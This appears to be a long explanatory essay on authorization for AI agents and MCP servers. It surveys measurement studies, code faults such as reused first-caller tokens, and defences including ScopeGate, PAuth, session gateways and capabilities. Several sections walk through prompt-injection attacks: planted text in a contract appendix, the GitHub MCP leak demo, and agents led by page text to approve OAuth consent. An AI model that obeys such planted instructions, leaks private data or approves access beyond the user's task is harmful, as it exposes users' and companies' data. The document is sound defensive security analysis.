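Other researchers keep the wider access and tailor each reply. Li et al. (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, would give one person a detailed summary of a financial report and a junior analyst a more limited answer. This requires the model to judge roles and intentions, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement. In *Harness-MU* (2026), a program makes the decision for each user, and the model plans only how to answer or politely decline, without revealing who else has access. Both approaches need separate replies, so they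 suit private conversations better than a channel.

An answer can be wrong to post even if every member is allowed to read it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, points out that a disclosure can violate privacy by serving the wrong purpose. For example, five people in human resources may each have the right to open a colleague's medical note. If someone asks in their channel who is free on Thursday, the overlap rule would let the assistant quote that note in its reply.

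For Ana's company, the choices come out as follows:

| Case | Whose rights the service should check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks and waits for the answer | Ana's, through an exchanged token | The assistant can't show her more than she could open herself |
| Ana's own job runs while she is away | Ana's, through a refresh token with an end date | The job loses access when she does |
| The job needs one serious act | Ana's, with approval on her phone | The act is rare enough for her to read the request |
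| A fixed report for a department | A service identity that only this job uses | The result doesn't depend on who set it up, and nobody chooses what it reads |
| An answer in a shared channel | Those that all members have in common | Everybody in the channel can read it |

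## How many deployed servers check the user's rights?

Nobody has counted how many deployed servers check the user's rights. Since the spring of 2026, researchers have measured how many MCP servers require callers to log in, how many handle the login safely, and how many confuse one caller's permissions with another's. A server could do well on all three measures and still return a document that Ana isn't allowed to read, for example because it calls the document store with a shared key.

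The published figures also vary widely. One study found that 7 of 76 servers (9%) were open, and another found that 380 of 414 (92%) lacked OAuth. Most of that gap comes from how the researchers chose their servers.

### A count of live servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched for servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 distinct addresses and sent each one the message an MCP client uses to open a connection. Of these, 7,973 replied as an MCP server should. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found that 99 were genuine MCP servers.

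| What the server asks of a caller | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A server that asks for no credential can't check Ana's rights. A static key may belong to one person or to a whole company, and the count doesn't separate the two. So at most about 59% of these servers receive a credential that could identify a user.

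Most of the open servers that the researchers examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, so the 40.55% is not the share of servers that leak private data. One was a real customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

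To test a login flow, the researchers needed to register a client of their own at each server's authorization server. They kept only servers that advertised open registration, in which clients register themselves, and then removed those they couldn't test:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (All OAuth servers) | | 2,428 |
| Advertised no open registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicated another server | 387 | 731 |
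| Needed no login after all | 32 | 699 |
| Blocked or failed the test | 573 | 126 |
| Completed the login without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

The 119 servers are 4.9% of those with OAuth. Among the 573 that blocked or failed the test, 316 had strict company access controls. Those are probably the servers most like the one in front of Ana's document store, so the study provides little evidence about them.

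The researchers connected to each of the 119 servers with the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor and recorded the traffic. A program reconstructed each login from the recording and then sent altered requests. For example, it tried to register a client with an attacker's address, leave out PKCE, and use the same login code twice. It raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand.

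| Category | Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Anyone can register a client that receives codes at any address | 114 |
| | The login system accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | The first login uses PKCE but the upstream login doesn't | 12 |
| | An attacker can change the return address carried through the upstream login | 7 |
| Open client environment | A client can skip or weaken PKCE | 81 |
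| | The consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The login system doesn't hold clients to their registered address | 28 |
| | A used code works again | 6 |
| | The value that ties a reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

(The rows add up to 335, ten more than the stated total. The difference is too small to matter here.)

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, but that figure overstates the problem. The researchers tested only servers with open registration and counted it as a flaw if registration accepted any address, as it did at 114 of them. Open registration exists so that unknown clients can supply their own addresses, and the danger depends largely on whether the consent page warns the user. Even without the registration category, the result would be poor, because 102 servers had a flaw in the open-client category.

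Attackers can also combine the flaws. At one server, which let agents edit documents in a shared workspace, an attacker could substitute their own return address and leave out PKCE. A user who clicked the attacker's link and approved the login would have given the attacker control of their account. The researchers tested only with their own accounts. The disclosures led to nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

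### Audience checks and forwarded tokens

Of the 119 servers, 81 also logged in to an upstream service for the user. Only these 81 could have a delegated-authorization flaw, and 18 of them did. The fair rate is therefore 22%, rather than the 15% that the researchers report for all 119 servers.

Neither of the two flaws in that category concerns the token itself. Zhou and colleagues list audience validation among the Model Context Protocol's requirements, but none of the nine flaw types covers the protocol's rules on audience checks and forwarded tokens.

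A tester could check the audience rule by logging in to two MCP servers that share an authorization server, then presenting the first server's token to the second. Forwarding is harder to see because it happens between the MCP server and the upstream API, but a tester could try the MCP token directly at the upstream API. If the API accepted it, forwarding would be possible.

Some evidence of these errors comes from developers. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classified 833 GitHub discussions of faults. Its "token validation" type includes audience mismatches and tokens that a server forwards without verifying them. Its "authorization" type covers tools that run without checking the caller's permission. In a survey of 55 developers, 42% had encountered the first type and 40% the second.

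These percentages are shares of developers, not servers, and a developer who encountered a fault may have fixed it quickly. An audience mismatch can also be harmless to security, as when a misconfigured server rejects a valid token. The researchers chose projects with many reported faults to find different kinds, and about 4.6% of the developers they invited replied. They warn against using their fault counts to estimate how common the faults are.

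### When a later caller inherits the first caller's login

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied a fault that comes closer to the question of Ana's rights. They call it caller identity confusion, and it arises when a server can't tell which caller a permission belongs to. They describe three ways in which MCP servers handle authorization:

- The server runs any call it receives, without a check.
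- The server obtains authorization once, keeps the result and uses it for every later call.
- The server ties the authorization to the caller and asks again when a new caller arrives.

The middle arrangement can look correct in the code. Suppose the company's MCP server opens a login page at the document store, and its developer keeps the resulting token in one variable:

```
store_token = none        # one variable for the whole server

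function read_document(request):
    if store_token is none:
        store_token = log_in_at_store()
    return fetch_from_store(store_token, request.arguments.id)
```

Ana makes the first call at 09:00 and logs in. At 09:20 Ben asks for document 7305, which Ana is allowed to read but he isn't. The variable already holds Ana's token, so the server sends that to the store without asking Ben to log in. The store does its object-level check, finds that Ana may read the document, and returns it. The token has the right audience, and the store's log records Ana as the reader.

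If the legal director had logged in first, Ben could have read all 300 contracts instead of his 18. If Dan, the trainee, had logged in first, Ana would have lost access to nearly all of her own contracts and complained. A developer testing the server alone wouldn't notice either problem.

The remedy is to keep one store token per user and to look it up by the subject of the verified MCP token:

```
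user = verify(request.authorization_header).sub
token = store_tokens[user]
```

Huang and colleagues suggest a slightly different approach, with sample code that ties authorization to the calling program and its connection, in a session that starts when the client connects. MCP dropped sessions in its July 2026 revision. Because Ana and Ben use the same assistant, a check on the program would treat them as the same caller.

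### How common is the fault?

The researchers collected 6,137 server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from public sources. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, traces every path from the point where each tool starts running to a sensitive operation, such as reading a file or calling an outside service, and looks for an authorization check along the way. When the code alone was inconclusive, the program ran the server on the researchers' own machine and called the tool.

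They judged 2,846 projects, or 46.4%, insecure. Adding up their breakdown by type of server gives these totals:

| What the project's code does | Projects |
|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 1,279 |
| Checks once and reuses the result | 242 |
| Checks while running, but relies on shared memory or covers only some calls | 1,639 |

Some projects appear in more than one row. The pattern in the story of Ana and Ben is the rarest, at 3.9% of all projects, although the paper describes it as more prevalent than having no check. The last row probably includes similar cases, since something kept in shared memory may have come from another caller. A later caller could therefore inherit an earlier one's rights in between 242 and 1,881 projects.

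The headline percentage is also uncertain. The breakdown lists 2,554 projects as secure, and 737 are in neither group. Without those 737, the insecure share would be 52.7%. The researchers' program found about nine in ten authorization checks in a sample they checked by hand, and a missed check would make a secure project look insecure. Only 23 of the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub's form of a "like") counted as secure, so popularity did not reliably indicate security.

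The larger limit is that the researchers studied source code and didn't contact any deployed servers. Many MCP servers run on one person's laptop and serve only that person, so one caller can't be mistaken for another. The fault becomes dangerous when someone puts such a server on a network for colleagues to share, and the study can't show how often that happens.

### Why the surveys disagree

For *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 live servers and ran security tests on 414 of them. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

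The confirmed group included only servers that answered an opening message sent without a token. This removed most servers with OAuth before the count began, because any server that demanded a login at that point would have dropped out. Padilla accepts that the excluded servers may differ from the tested ones. Some of the 380 servers without OAuth used static keys, so lacking OAuth does not mean a server is open. Padilla counted the servers that would run a tool without any credential in only one scan, where 106 of 464 (23%) would do so.

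Many of these servers were probably experiments. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in that scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. But across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server's computer without authenticating. A stranger who calls such a tool gets whatever rights the server has.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found nearly the reverse. Of 179 addresses from two public directories (the official MCP registry and Smithery, a company that also hosts servers), 76 could be reached. Of those, 63 required a login, 7 were open and 6 failed during the test.

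Whether a server required a login depended mostly on who hosted it. Smithery puts its own login in front of the servers it hosts, and 53 of its 56 reachable servers required one, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. This login establishes that the caller has an account, but the server behind it may still use one key for everybody. The study appeared in September 2026, but one passage dates the measurement to June 2025, so it may describe a much younger group of servers.

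Only one of these projects measures servers against the current rules. *Agent authorization, on the record* (Brennenstuhl) presents letsauth, a small independent lab whose atlas compares 39 public servers, including those of Airtable, Asana, Atlassian and Zoom, with 23 requirements of the July 2026 revision. By 3 November 2026, the atlas had observations for 611 of the 897 server-requirement combinations (68%). It is an early preview, and each entry has a date and a method.

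A nightly program reads each server's public metadata without logging in. It can record, for example, that a server advertises PKCE or publishes the document that tells clients where to log in, but a server may not enforce the protections it advertises. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found that a client could omit or weaken PKCE at 81 of them, which the metadata would not have revealed. Metadata also cannot show whether a server rejects a token meant for another service.

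| Study | What it examined | How servers entered the sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | A search engine had indexed them | 40.55% ask for no credential |
| Zhou and colleagues | 119 live servers | They offered open registration and a login that testers could complete | All have a login flaw |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | They answered without a login | 91.8% have no OAuth |
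| Sohail | 76 live servers | A public directory listed them | 82.9% demand a login |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 code projects | Their source code was public | 46.4% have insecure authorization |
| Brennenstuhl | 39 live servers | The lab listed them | Varies by requirement |

The atlas is the most useful of these for a company choosing a server, because it names products. The 7,973 servers are the best sample of MCP servers in general, though search engines miss servers on private networks, where much company data is kept.

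### The test that nobody has run widely

A researcher can see from outside whether a server requires a login, and can test the login flow with a single account. Testing an object-level check takes two accounts with different rights and a record that only one of them may read. None of these surveys ran such a test.

Suppose a researcher opens accounts for two invented people, Xena and Yusuf, at the same service. Each creates a private record, X for Xena and Y for Yusuf. Xena logs in through an MCP client first, then Yusuf does, and each asks for both records. The pattern of answers shows what the server is doing:

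| How the server works | Xena asks for X | Xena asks for Y | Yusuf asks for X | Yusuf asks for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each user's rights | returned | refused | refused | returned |
| Uses a shared key without a check | returned | returned | returned | returned |
| Keeps the first caller's login | returned | refused | returned | refused |
| Is broken and refuses everything | refused | refused | refused | refused |

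All four calls are necessary, because a tester who only had Xena ask for Yusuf's record would see three of these servers refuse and might pass all three. The tester should also put an unusual phrase in each record and have the other person search for it, since a search tool can expose records that the reading tool protects. Yusuf could also share Y with Xena and then withdraw her access, to test whether the server then refuses her requests for it.

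The tester has to repeat this for every tool that takes a record number, because one tool may check permissions while another on the same server doesn't. One entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Grackle-Ai/Auth package* (2026) describes this fault in Grackle's MCP server. Most of the server's tools kept each agent to its own part of the work, but several tools that changed data did not. The server called its backend with a key that had full access, and the backend didn't check who was asking, so an agent under an attacker's influence could change other agents' tasks.

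Testing the 119 servers in the May study would require 238 accounts. If each server had ten such tools, the test would take 4,760 calls, which a program could easily make. Creating the accounts would take longer, since a company product may require two paid users in the same organization with different roles. The test would be easy to justify ethically because both accounts and both records belong to the tester.

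Researchers have run narrower tests on single systems. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes 192 attempts to read from a service where groups of agents store shared information. The service should have refused 164 and allowed 28. In a follow-up test, an agent with a low trust level fetched another group's record by its number, which only agents with a higher trust level should have been able to do. The service had correctly identified the agent from its key but returned the record anyway. After a fix at the end of May 2026, all 36 attempts at the same kind of request failed.

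*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) reported a better result for a live system that holds the data of many separate customers. The researchers took one real user's permissions and queried every customer table that the tools could reach, using a read-only copy of the database. No query returned data from outside the user's grant. An empty grant returned nothing. An unrelated grant returned only its own rows, which shows that the system wasn't simply refusing everything. The researchers also read the server's code and found that every tool that used the database went through the same filter. This is strong evidence that one deployment keeps customers' data separate, but it doesn't show whether the system limits which records each person may open within one customer's data.

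*Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a test that others could copy. It uses three invented departments with 100 documents each. The test runs 300 queries that the service should answer and 300 that ask for forbidden documents, such as a request from finance for engineering documents. It runs them all with and without an access filter and counts how often a forbidden passage comes back.

A company that operates its own MCP server can test it without waiting for a survey. Its employees already have different rights, so it can set up two test accounts, one with Ana's permissions and one with Ben's, and run the four calls on every tool before each release.

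## What can still go wrong within the user's own rights?

A document store that passes the four-call test on every tool won't show Ana a document she isn't allowed to read, but it can't stop the assistant from doing something she never asked for with her own documents.

Suppose the supplier sends an amended version of contract 7412, and the legal department files it in the store. In an appendix, the supplier has planted an instruction for any AI model reading it to email a rival firm's contract to an outside address. Ana asks the assistant to summarise the amendment. The assistant can also send email from her account, and its model follows the planted instruction.

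| Call | Does Ana have the right? | Does the token's scope cover it? | Has the company approved the assistant for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 7412 | Yes | Yes | Yes, it is a contract | Returned |
| Read 7355, the rival's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes, it is a contract | Returned |
| Email 7355 to an outsider | Yes, she may write to anyone | Yes | Yes | Sent |

Contract 7355 is one of the 45 that the assistant may read for Ana. Every service applied its checks correctly, but the supplier still got its competitor's prices.

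The assistant is not a confused deputy here under the two-part condition of Siu and colleagues, because Ana may read document 7355. If the condition is applied to the supplier instead of Ana, both parts hold, since the supplier may not read the document and the assistant may. But no service could run that test, because no token contains the supplier's name. Surapani and colleagues describe the difficulty with two graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. The store can follow the first graph from Ana to the assistant, but it has no record that the call for 7355 originated in a supplier's appendix.

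Checking Ana's rights still limits the damage. The planted passage can expose 45 contracts, while an assistant with a shared key could have sent out any of 10,000 documents. If the legal director had asked for the summary, the same passage could have exposed 300 contracts, so the people with the widest rights are the most valuable targets.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documented this pattern in widely used software. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report) on a public repository, so they filed one containing planted instructions. They then connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server and asked Claude to look at the open issues.

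The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The account's owner had the right to make all of these calls. Invariant Labs stressed that the tools were trustworthy and the server's code was not at fault. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call, so the attack works only if the user approves calls without reading them or has chosen "Always Allow", as many do.

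In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the demonstration, Willison calls the combination that allowed the leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three stops the leak, but each removal has a drawback.

The researchers proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, so that an agent that has read the public issue cannot then reach the private data. They enforce this rule with a product that their company sells. The rule would also block legitimate work, such as fixing a bug that involves two repositories.

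They also argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing its server, which was a little too pessimistic. GitHub (2025) later offered a "lockdown mode" that removes the untrusted content. In a public repository, the server withholds issues and pull requests whose authors lack push access, the right to change the code directly. Developers have to turn the mode on, and while it is on, a maintainer can't get the agent's help with strangers' bug reports.

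GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a fault in lockdown mode itself. A server running over HTTP in this mode kept the first user's credentials and used them for every later user's lockdown queries. Huang and colleagues found the same failure to tell callers apart in many MCP projects.

Neither remedy fits Ana's case well. The store can't withhold the untrusted text because it is inside the contract she wants summarised, and the assistant's job is to read the private data. The easiest thing for the company to remove is the email tool.

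### When the agent presses "approve"

Several protections in OAuth and MCP depend on a person reading a page and clicking. If the assistant controls a browser where Ana is logged in, it can click for her. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measures how easily text on a web page can make an assistant do this.

Hossen built a web server with a page for the agent to read and, at a separate address, a consent page where an account holder approves access. In both scenarios tested, the user's request named no program or address. In the first, the user asked for a summary, and a two-sentence note on the page, worded as an ordinary workflow step, led the agent to the consent page, where an outside program was requesting access to the account. In the second, the user asked the agent to finish the setup tasks in a guide, and the guide supplied an outside address that would receive the account's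 billing events.

The agents used an open-source browser framework with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. Without a defence, they completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 registrations). When a harmless note replaced the planted one, they sent no such request in any of 92 runs. The agents approved the request even though the consent screen displayed a permission with the word "privileged" in its name, and one version included an instruction to review the details first.

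Hossen then added a policy to the agent's prompt, saying that only the user's task could authorize a grant and that page text could not extend it. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded, and 1 of 10 legitimate approvals no longer went through. With the same policy, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, which used standard OAuth wording and marked the planted note as untrusted in the page's code. A developer who tested only that version would have thought the policy worked.

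With only ten runs, the true success rate behind the 7 of 10 result could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Success also depends on the model and the wording. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none with GPT-5.4, so the 73 out of 73 result applies only to a direct note in plain view.

For Ana, a wrongly approved program could do more harm than one wrongly sent email. The program would hold a genuine token with her as the subject, and it could keep reading after the assistant had finished. The company's 300-contract limit on the assistant wouldn't apply to the program. With the scope `documents.read`, it could read all 120 of Ana's documents.

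Hossen's remedy is a check in the service that records the approval. Before the agent starts, the service receives a set $V$ of the approvals that the user's task authorizes. It accepts a request from client $c$ for account $a$ only if

$$(c, a) \in V$$

A task to write only a summary has an empty $V$. With this check in place, the agents still sent the request in all 70 attack runs, several times in some runs, and the service rejected all 103 requests. The service allowed the action in all 73 runs whose task named that action. When the task named one account and the page contained a request for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an approval for the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the service rejected each one. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all 8 of its runs.

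These results show that the check works if $V$ is correct. In the experiment, $V$ came from a configuration file or from a simple program that recognised two task wordings. The check didn't compare the requested scope with the task, which a real service would have to do. The service would also need a way to identify when an agent was using the browser.

An authorization server can therefore no longer treat a click in Ana's session as proof that she made the choice. It could send the approval request to her phone through CIBA, because the assistant can't operate the phone. The experiment didn't include a second device or a fresh login, however. Ana might still approve on bad advice. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the check stopped, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the request. The prompt on her phone should therefore identify the program and the account from the login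 system's own records. The company could also let only administrators approve new programs, so that a click in Ana's session couldn't approve one.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the right functions. A developer could block a bad call in the framework, before it reaches any service. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

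In all three, the developer chooses which tools an agent can use, which the audit calls capability gating. (This sense of "capability" is unrelated to Hardy's.) By default, none of them checks whether a particular call with particular values is allowed. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. They can check that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number has the same form as a customer's.

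The Stripe toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with a restricted API key, but it forwards the amount, customer and payment reference as the model wrote them. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may check more. Both this audit and Dantuluri and Sundi's found that LangGraph leaves such checks to the developer.

If the service behind the tool checks Ana's rights, this gap doesn't let her exceed them. But a refund agent usually uses the merchant's own key, so nothing checks the model's choice of account before the refund is paid.

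A companion benchmark by the same researcher measured how often models attempt such calls. It used planted text to urge models to take an unauthorized action, presented as a step in the user's task. Issuing the call counted as an attempt, though a sandbox prevented any real effect.

| Group | Models | Mean attempt rate | Range of the examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper models suited to high-volume work | 12 | 0.603 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
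| Flagship models | 15 | 0.189 | 0.00 to 0.087 |

The cheaper models attempted the action about 3.2 times as often as the flagship models. The averages have no confidence intervals, and some flagship models had rates far above their group's average. The rate also depended on the wording of the planted text. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the text was crude and in all of them when it fitted the task.

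Mellafe Zuvic proposes a control called ScopeGate, a program that decides on each call before the tool runs. It applies rules that the operator wrote in advance and that no model can change:

| Stage | The call fails if |
|---|---|
| Scope | The tool isn't on the operator's list |
| Authorization | An argument, such as the destination account, isn't among the approved values |
| Money | The amount isn't an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling |
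| Idempotency | A call that needs a unique key, which guards against accidental repeats, doesn't have one |
| Default | The program meets an error |

In the test, which used a simulated merchant, LangChain executed a payout to an attacker's account and ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The test suite caught a mistake in an earlier version, which had accepted "not a number" as an amount because that value never counts as greater than the ceiling.

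One researcher wrote the audit, the benchmark, the control and the attacks on it, so other people's attacks might be more effective. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show that the control reliably allows legitimate work, because a control that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten. The finding about the frameworks is the most reliable, since anyone can check it by reading the same code.

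In Ana's company, such a control could restrict the email tool to colleagues and known suppliers. It would stop the assistant from sending contract 7355 to a stranger, but not to the supplier who planted the text, because Ana writes to that supplier every week and the address would be on the allowed list.

### Authorizing the operation and its values

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that even a scope with a spending cap is too loose to hold an agent to the user's instruction. With a cap of $500, an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499.

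In their system, PAuth, each service works out for itself which calls the task requires:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and a program between the agent and the services sends it to each service.
2. Each service has its own language model translate the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model sees only the task and the tool descriptions, so text planted in a document can't reach it.
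3. Ordinary code extracts from that program the call that this service should receive, with a formula for each value. The result is a "slice".
4. When a service returns a value, it signs the value together with a record of how it was obtained, so the agent can't alter either.
5. The next service checks the signature, recomputes each value and compares it with the call. If they differ, the service asks the user.

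In the researchers' example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, provided the balance is over $1,000. Simplified, the slice at Chase is:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my_card)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my_account, my_card, balance / 4)
```

If Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to the card. For a transfer of $301, or of $300 to anyone else, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. Neither a scope nor a structured request under RFC 9396 could have stated the amount beforehand, because nobody knew the balance yet.

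The PAuth evaluation covered 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agent security, and 634 calls that departed from those tasks. With the tasks rewritten to spell out every value, PAuth let all 100 through without asking the user, and it stopped all 634 stray calls to ask the user. With the original wording, 71 tasks went through. The other 29 led to a question because they contained instructions such as "read this file and do what it says" or left out a necessary detail.

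Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model, and this happens once per task for each service. If the company's staff gave the assistant 40,000 tasks a month and each involved three services, the monthly bill would be between $240 and $4,560.

For Ana's summary, the store would expect a call to read 7412 and would ask her before releasing 7355. The email service would expect no call. This improves on the rights check, but it depends on the request specifying every value. A request for "the supplier's contract" doesn't give the number, so the assistant has to search for it, and a small difference between its search and the store's translation would make the store ask Ana. PAuth also can't predict text that a model writes, so if Ana asked the assistant to email a summary to Ben, the email service would have to ask her about the message.

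The assistant may fill the gaps in a task before submitting it, and the user then confirms the new text. A compromised assistant could write 7355 there, and Ana would have to notice the number. Sharma and colleagues say their system has to trust the user to review every task carefully. The system also shows the text of each task to the services that check it, so an outside carrier could read why Ana wants its records.

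### Remembering what the session has already done

The store and the email service each receive one call that is harmless on its own. Only a program with access to both calls can detect that the assistant has read a confidential contract and is now writing to an outsider. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such combinations as one of the two main gaps in agent authorization.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a gateway that every tool call passes through and that keeps a list of what the agent has done in the session. The company sorts its tools into types of action and writes down which pairs must not occur together. Let $H$ be the set of action types already used and $X$ the set of forbidden pairs. The gateway refuses a new action of type $t$ if

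$$\{h, t\} \in X \quad \text{for some } h \in H$$

If the company forbids combining the reading of a confidential document with sending something outside the company, the gateway refuses the email to the supplier whatever its content. The company can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a contract, copying it to an internal file and then sharing the file. The gateway also compares each call with the purpose declared by the person or program that started the session, and it requires a single-use human approval for high-impact actions.

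To test the gateway without relying on a model's good sense, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call into the agent's work after the first legitimate one. Rates are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Benchmark | No gateway | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | InjecAgent, 544 cases | 100% | 0% |
| Harm through one permitted action | InjecAgent, 510 cases | 100% | 60.4% |
| Stealing data | AgentDojo, four settings | 75–100% | 0% |
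| Destroying data | AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

(InjecAgent is another collection of simulated attacks, and its cases tested the rules without a live model.) The assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker is sound. Muruaga cites a contest in which all 13 leading models complied with some of the 272,000 attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who planted text in 1,000 documents could expect five successes.

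The gateway makes 99% of its decisions in 0.24 milliseconds or less, so unfinished tasks are a larger drawback than delay. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of users' tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them.

The protection depends on how complete the list of pairs is. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent rules, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. A single harmful action doesn't form a pair with anything, which explains the 60.4%. An attack spread over two sessions also gets through, because the gateway checks for pairs only within a session. If the planted passage made the assistant save the contract's terms in its memory on Monday and email them on Tuesday, the gateway would block neither action. MCP no longer has sessions of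 its own, so the company also has to decide where a session ends.

Muruaga works alone and also designed the adaptive attacks. All the benchmarks are synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence of how many of a real company's tasks the gateway would block. In a purchasing department, reading a contract and then sending it outside the company is ordinary work, because staff send suppliers copies of their own contracts. The declared purpose can lift the ban on this combination for such a task. If the purpose names only document 7412, the gateway still refuses 7355, but if it covers all contracts, the supplier gets the rival's contract too.

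### Requests that carry their own right

An older school of computer security would say that these systems are repairing a basic design mistake. The model supplies the document number, but the right to read the document comes from the list of permissions under Ana's name, so planted text can supply a number and use Ana's right to read that document. After the compiler accident, Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are references that carry their own access rights.

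*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the principle behind it "No Designation Without Authority", meaning that a program can't name a resource it has no right to use. If Ana gives the assistant a reference to 7412 that permits reading, the assistant has no way to ask for 7355. The store doesn't need to look anything up under her name, and whoever wrote the appendix gains nothing by mentioning another contract.

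Miller and colleagues pointed out a practical difference between access control lists and capabilities, which are commonly believed to hold the same information, like the rows and columns of one table. An administrator who maintains access control lists needs a fairly stable set of names, so the lists contain user accounts. A capability system can treat each running program as a separate party, so each run of Ana's assistant could have its own small set of rights without an administrator creating an account for it.

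They also answered the objection that nobody can take a capability back. The owner can hand out a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the resource, and keep the ability to switch it off. When Ana leaves the project, the store switches off the forwarder for 7412, and the assistant's reference stops working.

A language model can repeat in its output any secret it has read, including a capability. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for agents, treats every call the model writes as an untrusted request. A separate gateway checks the capability before passing the call to the tool. Each capability works only within its own session and line of agents, so a copy leaked in an email would be useless elsewhere.

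*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, argues that services should require proof that a request is authorized instead of asking who the caller is. It adds that a permission covering several resources brings back the confused deputy problem, because the requester again has to name one of them separately. The requester should first narrow the permission to that single resource and use only the narrowed permission.

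The reply is that the system already has a record of which 120 documents Ana may see. Every system that people log in to has such rules, and administrators update them as people change jobs. But a person or a program has to decide what "summarise the amendment" requires, and has to do this again for every task, because no system has a record of it. A wrong decision either blocks the work or gives the assistant too much access.

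Bucci and colleagues concede that nobody can know in advance what permissions a language model will need, since it works out its method along the way. For example, an agent that pays bills the day before they are due needs permission to move money, and could use that permission for something else. If the agent requests each new permission separately, consent fatigue can lead the user to grant everything at once.

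### Three tasks for Ana's assistant

How much these objections matter depends on what Ana asks for. Suppose the supplier's planted text tries to get hold of a rival's terms during three different tasks:

- In the first, Ana selects contract 7412 on her screen and asks for a summary. The text directs the assistant to send 7355 to a stranger.
- In the second, she asks the assistant to email the supplier a copy of 7412. The text directs it to attach 7355 as well.
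- In the third, she asks it to compare the delivery terms in all 45 contracts and write to the supplier asking for better ones. The text directs it to mention the rivals' prices.

| Check | Summary | Copy to the supplier | Comparison and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's rights only | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| ScopeGate, with known suppliers as permitted recipients | Stopped | Leak | Leak |
| Bounded Agents, with reading and sending outside as a forbidden pair | Stopped | Stopped if the declared purpose names only 7412 | Leak if the declared purpose lifts the ban |
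| PAuth | Ana gets a question | Ana gets a question | Ana gets a question |
| Capabilities for what the task names | Stopped | Stopped | Leak |

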